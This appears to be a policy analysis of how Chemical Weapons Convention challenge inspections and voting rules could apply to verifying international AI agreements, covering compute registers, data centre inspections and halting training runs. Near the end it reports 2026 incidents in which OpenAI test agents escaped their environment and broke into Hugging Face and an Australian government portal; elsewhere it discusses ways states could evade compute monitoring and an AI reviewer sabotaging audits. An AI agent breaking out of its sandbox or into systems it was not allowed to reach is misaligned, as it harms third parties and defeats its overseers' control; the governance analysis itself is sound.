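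Better evidence of deterrence would be a declaration that a government corrected after another state threatened to request an inspection. India and South Korea are possible examples, since they declared stockpiles after joining the treaty, and Tucker says they had denied having any for many years. Albania is another, having declared a stockpile several years after it joined, according to Masterson. Neither Tucker nor Masterson reports that anyone had threatened these countries with an inspection, and they may have had other reasons, such as wanting help to destroy old weapons safely. Any threat that did play a part was probably made in private, and the governments would have had good reason to keep it secret.

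Records from inside a weapons programme would be better still, because they could show whether officials moved, reduced or abandoned work for fear of an inspection. Such records may be among the thousands of pages that inspectors found in Syria in May 2026. The inspectors could also ask the people who ran the programme whether anyone in Assad's government ever planned for a challenge inspection or expected one.

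## 2023 to 2026: challenge inspections in proposals for verifying AI agreements

In November 2023 more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, met in Britain and acknowledged that many risks from AI call for international cooperation, but they did not create any inspectors. Several groups of researchers have since looked to arms control for ways to catch a government that cheats on an AI agreement, and some of their plans include challenge inspections. These plans are not government policy.

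Most of these proposals focus on computing power. Developers create a model like the one behind ChatGPT through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so they are easier to find than a computer program. An agreement could limit the number of calculations in a training run and make states declare every large group of chips. Inspectors would look for undeclared data centres and for banned training runs inside declared ones.

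### How much the proposals borrow

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international security arrangements, including the CWC. It correctly reports the 12-hour deadline and the three-quarters majority for stopping a challenge inspection. It also says that nuclear inspections and the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections "played crucial roles" in making the agreements effective. It does not mention that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Unlike the nuclear inspections, which took place, challenge inspections could therefore have helped only as a threat, and the paper offers no evidence that the threat worked. It suggests challenge inspections for AI without saying who could request or stop one.

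*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for halting large training runs worldwide, with challenge inspections of facilities suspected of exceeding the limits on computing power. Its discussion of the CWC lists challenge inspections among the OPCW's working tools, again without noting that they have never been used, and gives no rule for requesting or refusing one. The paper concludes that the OPCW's methods make it difficult for a state to hide a chemical weapons programme, but Syria hid munitions for more than ten years.

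The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, keep a register of chips and restrict some research.

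Article X of the draft lets any member request a challenge inspection of a suspected site based on "credible information". An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, must approve the inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Once the Council approves, the host has 24 hours to open the site, while the CWC gives a host up to 108 hours after the inspectors land. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, and the new agency would keep lists of approved names, presumably to stop a host from using this power to stall.

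The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country, unless the Council changes the number. The CWC's negotiators rejected such quotas. The limit would hardly matter if governments were as reluctant to request AI inspections as they have been to request chemical ones.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the article on the CWC, but they require a consensus vote to start an inspection, whereas the CWC lets the Executive Council vote to stop one. Their commentary quotes the CWC's right to request an inspection anywhere but doesn't mention the CWC's voting rule or that nobody has used the procedure. Seven months later, Scher (2026) acknowledged in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the right "has not yet been exercised".

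That paper instead proposes that inspectors carry out international search warrants for properties, files and computers, at short notice as under the CWC. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve each warrant. Governments would not have to vote on every case, but a government could still obstruct the system by never agreeing to a judge, much as the United States disabled the WTO's appeal court by blocking appointments.

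The table compares the rules that each work gives where it proposes these inspections.

| Proposal | Who may request | What inspectors may visit | Who can refuse | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case studies, 2024 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None for AI |
| Limits on computing power, 2025 | Not specified | Facilities suspected of exceeding the limits | Not specified | None |
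| Draft treaty, 2025 | Any member | Any suspected site in a member state | Any member of the Executive Council | Consensus to start |
| Search warrants, 2026 | Not specified | Properties, files and computers | Possibly a judge | None |

### Finding the building

Inspectors can test a suspicion only if someone knows where to send them, which was also the difficulty in Syria. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips. In its table of ways to find hidden facilities, six of the eight rely on satellites and five include whistleblower protections, but the table has no row for inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections as a way to find undeclared chips, and suggests combining them with satellite images or news reports that point to a suspect site. It also suggests having inspectors visit during construction to check the design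 for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from other facilities.

How easily an intelligence agency could find a data centre depends on its size. The next table gives Scher and colleagues' judgements for data centres of different sizes, measured in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Their draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. They estimate that 16 chips would need two years to reach that limit. The other times in the table are calculated from this estimate and assume that large groups of chips work as efficiently as small ones, so they are somewhat too short.

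| Hidden chips | How hard they are to find | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years |

A site with 1,000 chips would worry an inspector most, because it could reach the limit in under two weeks and intelligence agencies might not notice it. Even a much larger site could reach the limit before inspectors arrived. Under the draft, a state has five days to answer a formal question about its compliance, and 10,000 hidden chips could reach the limit four times in that period. The Council then has no deadline for approving an inspection. An AI inspection would therefore probably discover a past violation more often than it interrupted one in progress.

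### What inspectors could establish

Suppose Arden suspects that a warehouse in Belmar contains a secret data centre, and Belmar says it stores films for a streaming service. Inspectors could largely settle the question by going inside. If they found AI chips, they could count them, note the type and compare the serial numbers with the register, which the draft treaty would require every state to update every 90 days. A group of more than 16 unregistered chips would be a violation whatever Belmar used them for. This is an advantage over chemical inspections, where whether there is a violation often depends on the owner's purpose.

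Finding out what the chips have been doing is harder. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, explain that inspectors could use a site's electricity consumption to make a rough estimate of how many calculations it had carried out. A site that drew almost no power could not have hosted a large training run, but a high reading would be ambiguous, because running a finished model for customers also uses power.

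Inspectors could also examine the cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. If Belmar claimed that a site only answered customers' questions, inspectors could check whether its cables were too slow for training. They would also want to know whether anyone had recently replaced them.

Wasil and colleagues, in their paper on verification methods, think that inspectors at a data centre could probably find direct evidence of a banned training run only if the chips kept some kind of activity log. Inspectors could also visit the company that developed the model to interview staff, audit documents and perhaps review the code. Scher expects inspectors to find written records on such visits, because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments.

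The draft treaty provides a way to test whether a declared training run matches its records. Before starting any run above 10^22 calculations, a state would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. The agency could later repeat part of the run. For example, if the operator saved a copy of the model every hour, inspectors could choose two consecutive copies and run the declared code on the declared data, starting from the earlier copy. If this produced the later copy, the record for that hour would probably be accurate.

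Such a test would confirm that the declared work took place, but the chips might also have done other work. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and its operator accounts for 95% of their time. The missing 5% equals 45,000 days of work by a single chip. By the draft's figures, a banned training run takes about 11,700. The operator could therefore have hidden nearly four such runs in the missing time, so inspectors would have to account for almost all of the chips' time.

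### What inspectors could miss

A trained model is a file that its owner can copy. If each weight takes up one byte, a model with a trillion weights fills one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The draft treaty allows officials to inspect people and vehicles leaving a site during the 24 hours before access, whereas the CWC forbids searching people. But the draft's Article X does not mention the site's internet connection. A fast commercial line of ten gigabits a second could transmit the same file in less than 15 minutes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that states might jointly monitor network traffic in and out of data centres to reduce this risk.

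Even inspectors who found a banned model could not be sure they had found every copy. Destroying a stock of nerve agent removes the danger it posed, but deleting a model achieves little if its owner has kept another copy.

A government could also divide the work among several sites. Eight buildings with 16 chips each could together reach the draft's limit in about three months, if the slow connections between them did not delay the work. This would break the rules, because the draft counts chips that work together as a single group wherever they are. But an inspector who visited any one of the buildings would find a permitted number of chips. Scher and colleagues would ban research into training methods that divide the work this way, partly because such methods would undermine inspections.

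An operator who controls the computers may be able to delete or invent log entries, and Scher and colleagues believe that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring. A wiped chip also holds far less evidence of its past work than a cleaned reaction vessel. Missing records would still look suspicious, and the host would have to explain them, but a fault or routine deletion could be a believable excuse.

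Inspections of data centres would be least useful against small research projects. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. For detecting banned research, he ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering above inspections.

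### Which secrets need protection

Inspectors at a data centre could see much more than they needed to check compliance. A model's weights are the most valuable secret, because anyone who copied them could use the model without paying to train it. By contrast, a foreign inspector who saw a chemical reactor would still have to work out how to build one. A company would also want to protect its training code, which may contain techniques that its rivals lack. Training data can include medical records, bank details and classified documents, and a cloud provider's computers also hold its customers' files.

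The AI proposals contain ideas similar to the CWC's managed access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. This protects secrets well but catches only widespread cheating. If an operator had tampered with 50 racks out of 1,000, inspectors who checked 20 would miss all of them about 35% of the time. If the operator had tampered with only ten, inspectors would have to check about 260 racks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

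Under the draft treaty, inspectors could read training code and data at the site under supervision, while the host logged what they opened, but they could not take away any data or storage devices. This would make it harder to steal a large file, but it would not stop an expert from remembering a clever technique. The draft also allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. The reduced access would also give a government with a secret AI project a good reason to put it on a military base.

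### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Other methods would let inspectors check compliance without seeing the underlying material. Meters outside the computers can measure power, heat and network traffic without reading any files. Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match. This would resemble the restricted software that OPCW inspectors can use on chemical samples.

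Scher also proposes using AI to review a company's code. The AI might report to inspectors that a program contained a banned training method and keep everything else confidential. He notes that inspectors would have to be sure that the AI saw all the relevant code every time, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not itself sabotaging the review.

These methods are at very different stages. The table summarises how ready they are, according to the proposals of 2025 and 2026.

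| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting a site and counting chips | How many there are and of what type | Usable now |
| Shared cameras and checks at the gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Less than two years |
| Slow connections between chips | That large training runs are impractical | Works with the training methods of 2025 |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the records match | Proposed, with no date |
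| Code review by AI | Whether the code breaks a rule | Related tools exist, but not for this purpose |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | What the chips are doing | Two to five years from late 2025 |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The scale's creators consider its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The top level includes short-notice inspections, but also destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring to detect deliberate deception. These ratings are compatible because governments could send people to count chips today, but do not yet have a dependable way to find out what a dishonest owner has done with them.

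Monitoring built into the chips might eventually provide one. The estimate of two to five years dates from 2024 and applies to technology that could resist a capable government trying to cheat in secret. Scher and colleagues still used it at the end of 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since. They thought engineers might be able to add such monitoring to existing chips within one or two years, if someone was already tracking where the chips were.

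Until better methods exist, the draft treaty requires the owner of a group of chips to switch them off if the agency cannot tell whether they are doing something banned. Inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off, which they could do without seeing any weights, code or customer data. Because the owner would lose the use of the chips, a company with nothing to hide might prefer to let the inspectors see more.

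## Applying the vote to stop to an AI agency

Few plans for an AI agency say how its members would vote. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) borrows from the CWC for a draft treaty that limits the computing power used in a training run, but leaves the agency itself to later negotiations. Scher and colleagues propose a voting rule that requires both the United States and China to approve every challenge inspection. Neither draft adopts the CWC's rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. An invented agency makes it easier to see what that rule would change.

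### A council of 25

Suppose an agency that limits training runs has a council of 25 governments and copies the CWC's fractions. Three-quarters of 25 is 18.75, so stopping an inspection takes 19 votes. If the council instead had to approve each inspection by two-thirds of its members, approval would take 17 votes. Under either rule, the requesting state and the state to be inspected cannot vote.

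If both states have seats, 23 governments can vote. Under a vote to stop, the inspection goes ahead if at least five of them withhold their votes, because opponents then have at most 18 votes, too few to stop it. Under a vote to start, seven governments can prevent the inspection by withholding their votes, since that leaves supporters with at most 16.

| Seats held by the two states | Governments that can vote | Withheld votes that let an inspection proceed (19 to stop) | Withheld votes that block one (17 to start) |
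|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 23 | 5 | 7 |
| One | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| None | 25 | 7 | 9 |

As in the OPCW's Council, the two rules' results differ most when many governments abstain. If 15 governments favoured an inspection, two opposed it and six abstained, the inspection would go ahead under a vote to stop but fall two votes short under a vote to start.

Absences have the same effect, and some governments would probably miss a meeting called at a few hours' notice. If three of the 23 governments missed it, opponents would need 19 of the remaining 20 votes to stop the inspection. If five missed it, the remaining 18 could not stop the inspection even if they all voted to. A state could exploit this by filing its request just before a public holiday, so the agency would be wise to let governments vote remotely.

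### Blocs, weighted votes and vetoes

Suppose Belmar, the country with the suspicious fertiliser works, is also a leading AI power and has six close allies on the council. Its neighbour Arden asks to inspect a building in Belmar. The six allies vote to stop the inspection, but they need 13 of the other 17 governments to join them. Under a vote to start, the allies would only have to abstain, and Arden would need the support of all 17.

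The allies are even more useful when Belmar wants to inspect Arden. If they abstain, the other 17 governments cannot reach 19 votes, and the inspection goes ahead even if all 17 consider the request abusive. Five dependable allies are enough to guarantee any inspection a state wants. The CWC's negotiators meant the vote to protect states from harassment, but it would not protect them from a power with that many allies.

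Two rival powers with five allies each could inspect one another, and neither could prevent it. Both might accept that, but the 13 governments outside the two blocs would have less reason to like it, because either power could inspect them whenever it wanted. Lowering the number of votes needed to stop an inspection would help them, but it would also make it easier to shield Belmar. If 13 votes were enough, a state would need 11 allies to be sure of getting an inspection, while Belmar's six allies would need only seven more votes to stop one.

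The leading AI powers might demand more votes than other members. Suppose the council has 100 votes and divides them roughly according to how many AI chips each member has. The largest power gets 30, the second gets 24 and the other 23 members get two each. Stopping an inspection takes 75 votes, and starting one takes 67.

| Who asks to inspect whom | Votes left | Vote to stop (75 against) | Vote to start (67 in favour) |
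|---|---|---|---|
| One power asks to inspect the other | 46 | Always goes ahead | Never happens |
| A small member asks to inspect the largest power | 68 | Always goes ahead | Needs every remaining member |
| A small member asks to inspect another | 96 | Goes ahead if either power abstains | Fails if the largest power abstains |

In the first two rows, the excluded states hold so many votes that the rest of the council cannot stop an inspection. The agency could fix this by requiring three-quarters of the remaining votes instead. In a dispute between the two powers, 18 of the 23 small members could then stop the inspection.

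The effect of a veto depends on which decision it applies to. A great power that could veto inspections could block any inspection of its own data centres or those of its friends, while one that could veto only a decision to stop an inspection could force one on anybody. Scher and colleagues chose a veto on inspections for their two-member council. They expect the council to grow, but because it decides by consensus, every new member would gain a veto too.

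A vote to stop would not work in the draft treaty's two-member council if one member wanted to inspect the other. The inspection would always go ahead. If neither member could vote, nobody could stop it, and if both could vote but stopping it took consensus, the member that requested it would refuse. A vote to stop is a compromise only if the council has enough members that are neither accusing nor accused. It could still work for sites in other countries, where an inspection would proceed unless Washington and Beijing both objected.

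### What a mistake would cost

An AI agency might have to decide whether to inspect a building and whether to halt a training run. Mistakes in these two decisions have very different consequences.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the emergency button on an escalator to show two ways a stop can fail. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. People can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure riders.

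A needless halt is much more expensive than a needless inspection. During an inspection, officials have to escort the inspectors, engineers have to answer their questions, and some secrets are put at risk, but most of the chips can keep running. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 chips cost about $3.1 billion, and if they last four years, each idle day wastes about $2.1 million. A 30-day halt would waste $64 million, and a six-month halt about $390 million.

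The lost time could hurt more than the lost money. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A six-month halt for the leading American developers could therefore erase their lead. A rival government would have a strong motive to request such a halt, even if it believed the developers were complying.

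A similar dispute has already taken place inside one country. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a method of getting around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Even though no foreign rival had asked for the halt, the two sides disagreed about whether the evidence justified it.

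An example with invented numbers shows how the two decisions differ. Suppose a missed violation does 100 units of harm, a needless inspection does 2 and a needless halt does 60. Suppose also that when the suspicion is right, an inspection or a halt always prevents the harm from the violation.

| Chance that the suspicion is right | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of inspecting | Expected cost of halting |
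|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1.9 | 57 |
| 20% | 20 | 1.6 | 48 |
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 30 |
| 80% | 80 | 0.4 | 12 |

With these figures, an inspection is worthwhile once the chance of a violation exceeds about 2%. If inspectors caught only 30% of real violations, the threshold would rise to about 6%. A halt is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation exceeds 37.5%. A weak suspicion can therefore justify an inspection but not a halt.

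Abuse widens the gap between the losses from halting and from inspecting. Suppose the agency receives ten honest requests and six are right. Halting all ten runs would lose 240 units through needless halts, while ignoring the requests would lose 600, so halting is clearly better. Then rivals file ten more requests just to cause damage, and none of these is right. If the council cannot tell them apart, halting all 20 runs would lose 840 units, compared with 600 for doing nothing. The loss from inspecting all 20 sites would be only 28.

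These results depend heavily on how bad a missed violation would be. If the harm were 10,000 units instead of 100, a 0.6% chance of a violation would be enough to justify a halt, and it would make sense for halts to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them. Someone who fears human extinction, as Scher and colleagues do, could reasonably prefer that rule. But the calculation leaves out how governments would respond to several needless halts. If they left the agreement, the agency could no longer halt or inspect anything in their territory.

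### A two-step rule

The agency could let inspections go ahead unless there is a vote to stop them, and require a vote to start any lasting halt. It would also need a short-term order to keep a state from destroying evidence while the inspectors travel. The time limits in the table are suggestions.

| Measure | How it begins | Votes needed on a council of 25 | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
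| Inspection | Goes ahead on request | 19 to stop it within 12 hours | Until the inspectors finish |
| Preservation order | Takes effect with notice of the site | Ends if the council stops the inspection | 14 days |
| Lasting halt | Needs the council's approval | 17 to start it | 90 days, then a new vote |

The 14 days are based on the CWC's limits of about 120 hours for access, 84 for the inspection and 72 for the preliminary report. These limits add up to 11 and a half days, and the rest allows for the journey home. If the state had to give access within 24 hours, as Scher and colleagues propose, the three limits would add up to seven and a half days.

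Under the order, the host would have to leave its chips where they are and keep its logs and all copies of its models. Nobody could check this until the inspectors arrived, and a guilty government might delete everything. But the deletion would itself be a breach, and the inspectors would not have to prove what the files had contained.

Whether the order should also pause AI training depends on whether the site has been declared. At an undeclared site, a pause would barely affect an honest government. If Belmar's warehouse stores films, it has no training run to interrupt. If it secretly holds 10,000 chips, then without a pause they could reach the draft treaty's limit 12 times in 14 days. At a declared data centre, a two-week pause could cost an innocent company with 100,000 chips about $30 million, and the agency should already have inspectors or monitoring equipment there. It would therefore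 be reasonable for the order to pause training automatically at undeclared sites, but only require evidence to be preserved at declared ones.

A rival could still misuse repeated orders. Even under the draft treaty's cap of 20 inspections a year, it could keep a single site idle for 280 days with one 14-day pause after another. The agency could prevent this by requiring a "vote to start" before any second order for the same site within six months.

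The lasting halt would be hard to get, because abstentions would count against it. If 12 governments favoured a halt after an inspection of Belmar, four opposed it and seven abstained, it would fall five votes short of the 17 required. Belmar's six allies and one undecided government could block it even if the inspectors had found a banned training run. Lowering the threshold to a simple majority of 13 would make a halt harder to block, because 11 governments would have to withhold their votes. The council would have a better basis for its decision after the inspectors' report than on the first day, so a lower threshold would be easier to defend here than for a halt without an inspection.

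The council would also have to say what would end the halt. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. Anthropic's models returned after the company trained a filter against the method that worried the government. An international order could set a similarly specific condition, so that the developer would know what to fix and the council could not keep finding new reasons to extend the halt.

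Scher and colleagues' draft already uses a two-step rule for changing the limits on training. The head of the agency's technical staff can change them immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The draft otherwise makes it easier to pause a declared training run than to inspect a suspicious building. The staff can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, with no prior vote and no time limit, although either the United States or China can veto their decision. A challenge inspection needs both countries' approval first. The staff would know much more about a declared run, which is a good reason to let them pause it quickly but a weaker reason to make inspections of undeclared sites so difficult.

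None of these votes would be fast enough to stop an AI system that was already out of control, so someone close to the computers would have to do it. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that governments be able to contact developers or computing companies and have them stop a training run or withdraw a model, and that they rehearse this every few months. Miotti would require states to test similar plans regularly. An international agency could watch these drills, which would also show whether a government could carry out a halt ordered by the council.

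### Is the vote the slow part?

The CWC's 12-hour deadline is useful only if someone knows what to inspect, and two incidents in 2026 suggest that finding out can take far longer than 12 hours.

In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it first suspected a link on 19 July and discovered it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some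 stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the test. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and staff traced it to a test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Detection had worked, and the delay came from the decision, since the test continued by default when nobody chose to end it. A company could reverse that default for serious alerts, so that a test stops unless someone responsible clears it to continue.

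The Australian case took longer. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the company had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. Staff there found the message almost 36 hours later, in an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

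OpenAI said it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. One of its executives later told a parliamentary inquiry that it would have been better to give a warning with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

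| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Council vote under the CWC | 12 hours |
| Council vote under the test-ban treaty | 4 days |
| Notice of the location to access under the CWC | About 5 days |
| End of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's discovery of the link | 7 days |
| OpenAI's June alert to its discovery of the link | 23 days |
| Australian breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| Australian breach to OpenAI's email | 84 days |

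The last figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. If an agency had been waiting to inspect, a four-day vote instead of a 12-hour one would have added three and a half days to an 84-day delay.

The comparison is imperfect because these were break-ins rather than banned training runs, a large data centre is easier to notice than a few requests to a website, and no international inspectors were watching. But OpenAI eventually reported what it had found, while a government that was breaking an agreement would try to stop anyone from reporting it. Detection is therefore likely to be the slower step for hidden projects.

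Hours matter once a state knows that inspectors are coming, because it can copy and delete files quickly. But speeding up access would save more time than abolishing the vote. Cutting the wait for access from 120 hours to 24 would save four days, while abolishing a 12-hour vote would save half a day at most, and might save nothing if the inspectors spent those hours travelling. The voting rule matters more when a council has to approve an inspection, because if it cannot agree, the inspection may be delayed indefinitely.

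Monitoring equipment at declared data centres might raise an alarm within minutes, and a council meeting would then be the slowest part of the response. Members could avoid this delay by agreeing in advance that inspectors may check alarms at declared sites without a vote.

### Spies, nuisance requests and closed doors

Governments would worry that inspectors might steal their companies' secrets. A vote to stop would give them little help, since a spying mission with a plausible pretext would survive it, and a rival with five friends on the council could get its inspection through without one. Governments would have to rely on limits to what inspectors can see and take away. It would also matter who receives the results. Scher and colleagues tell inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but their draft also gives the United States and China everything the agency receives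 or produces, unfiltered. A French or Japanese company would have good reason to object. An agency that gave members only the inspectors' conclusions would be less threatening, though governments would have to trust its staff more.

Frivolous requests are a more manageable problem, because a needless inspection is fairly cheap and the agency could limit how many requests a state may have open at once. It could also require a deposit, which the state would lose if the council found that it had abused its right. A deposit would deter a poor country more than an AI power, for which the cost of an inspection would be trivial, while a limit on open requests would affect both equally. The limit should apply to the state making the requests, because if it applied to inspections in the host country, as in the draft treaty, a guilty government's friends could use it up on harmless sites.

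A great power could refuse to let the inspectors in, and no voting rule can force it to admit them. But refusal would be a clear breach, whereas under a vote to start, the same government might get its allies to block the request and never have to refuse. The other members could respond to a breach with sanctions or by cutting off the country's supply of chips. That would be a serious threat to most countries, but a weaker one to the United States, whose company Nvidia designs most AI chips, or to China, which is building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues would also allow sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Neither country seems likely to accept such action against itself, and since their proposed council decides by consensus, each could prevent it from finding a violation on its own territory.

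Another difficulty is that a treaty binds governments, but companies run most of the data centres. A government can act against a company quickly. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its model, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. But he finds that the United States has no general law on who may order an AI system to stop. The order to Anthropic was an export-control measure, and the government did not publish its legal basis. A country that joined an AI agency would need laws that let inspectors into private data centres and let officials enforce a halt. Otherwise a company could go to court, and its government could truthfully say it had tried to comply.

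Even a willing government might control only part of the system. A company in one country can train a model on chips in another, for customers in a third. Perez warns that stopping an AI agent in one place may leave it running elsewhere. An order to halt a training run would therefore have to apply to every member hosting computers used in the run, and the preservation order would have to cover copies of the model abroad.

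### Requests from the agency's own staff

All of this assumes that some government will request an inspection, and none ever has under the CWC. Governments would have similar reasons not to request inspections by an AI agency, since many of them would depend on American or Chinese companies for chips and AI services. The simplest remedy is to let the agency's own staff request inspections.

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives only states the right to request a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues' draft goes slightly further by letting the council consider an inspection because of an analysis by the agency's staff, even if no government has asked for one. The United States and China must still both approve before the staff can send anyone, so either country can veto an inspection.

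With a vote to stop, an inspection requested by the staff would go ahead unless 19 of the 25 council members voted against it. Only the host would lose its vote, so six other governments would have to withhold theirs for the inspection to proceed. That is one more than when a council member makes the request and loses its vote too. But no government would have to accuse another publicly or fear an inspection in retaliation.

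The effect on deterrence could be large. In the earlier example of a secret chemical plant, the risk of exposure was only about 1.4%, mainly because a request was unlikely. If the staff had a separate 30% chance of requesting an inspection, the risk would rise to about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why adding a second possible source of requests could do more than changing the voting threshold.

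The staff would need evidence of their own. Scher and colleagues expect their agency to rely mainly on intelligence from its members, so a government could pass its suspicions to the staff and let them make the accusation. That would protect informants, but it would also let a government use the agency against a rival without taking responsibility. The staff could reduce this danger by checking tips against chip registers, electricity data and satellite images they had obtained themselves. They could also collect reports from companies. According to Information Age, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, and Australia is considering a duty to report such incidents. If companies also had to report to an international agency, its staff could look for patterns that no single victim would see.

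Independence would be harder to secure than information. In the draft treaty, the United States and China appoint the head of the staff, can recall that person and set the budget. The head would think carefully before requesting an inspection in either country, much as the European Commission hesitated to fine Spain and Portugal. A single long term would help, as would requiring 17 of the council's 25 votes to dismiss the head. The agency could also inspect a few undeclared sites each year, chosen at random from a list of large buildings with high electricity use. These inspections would not accuse any country of a violation, and the staff would not have to decide which government to offend.
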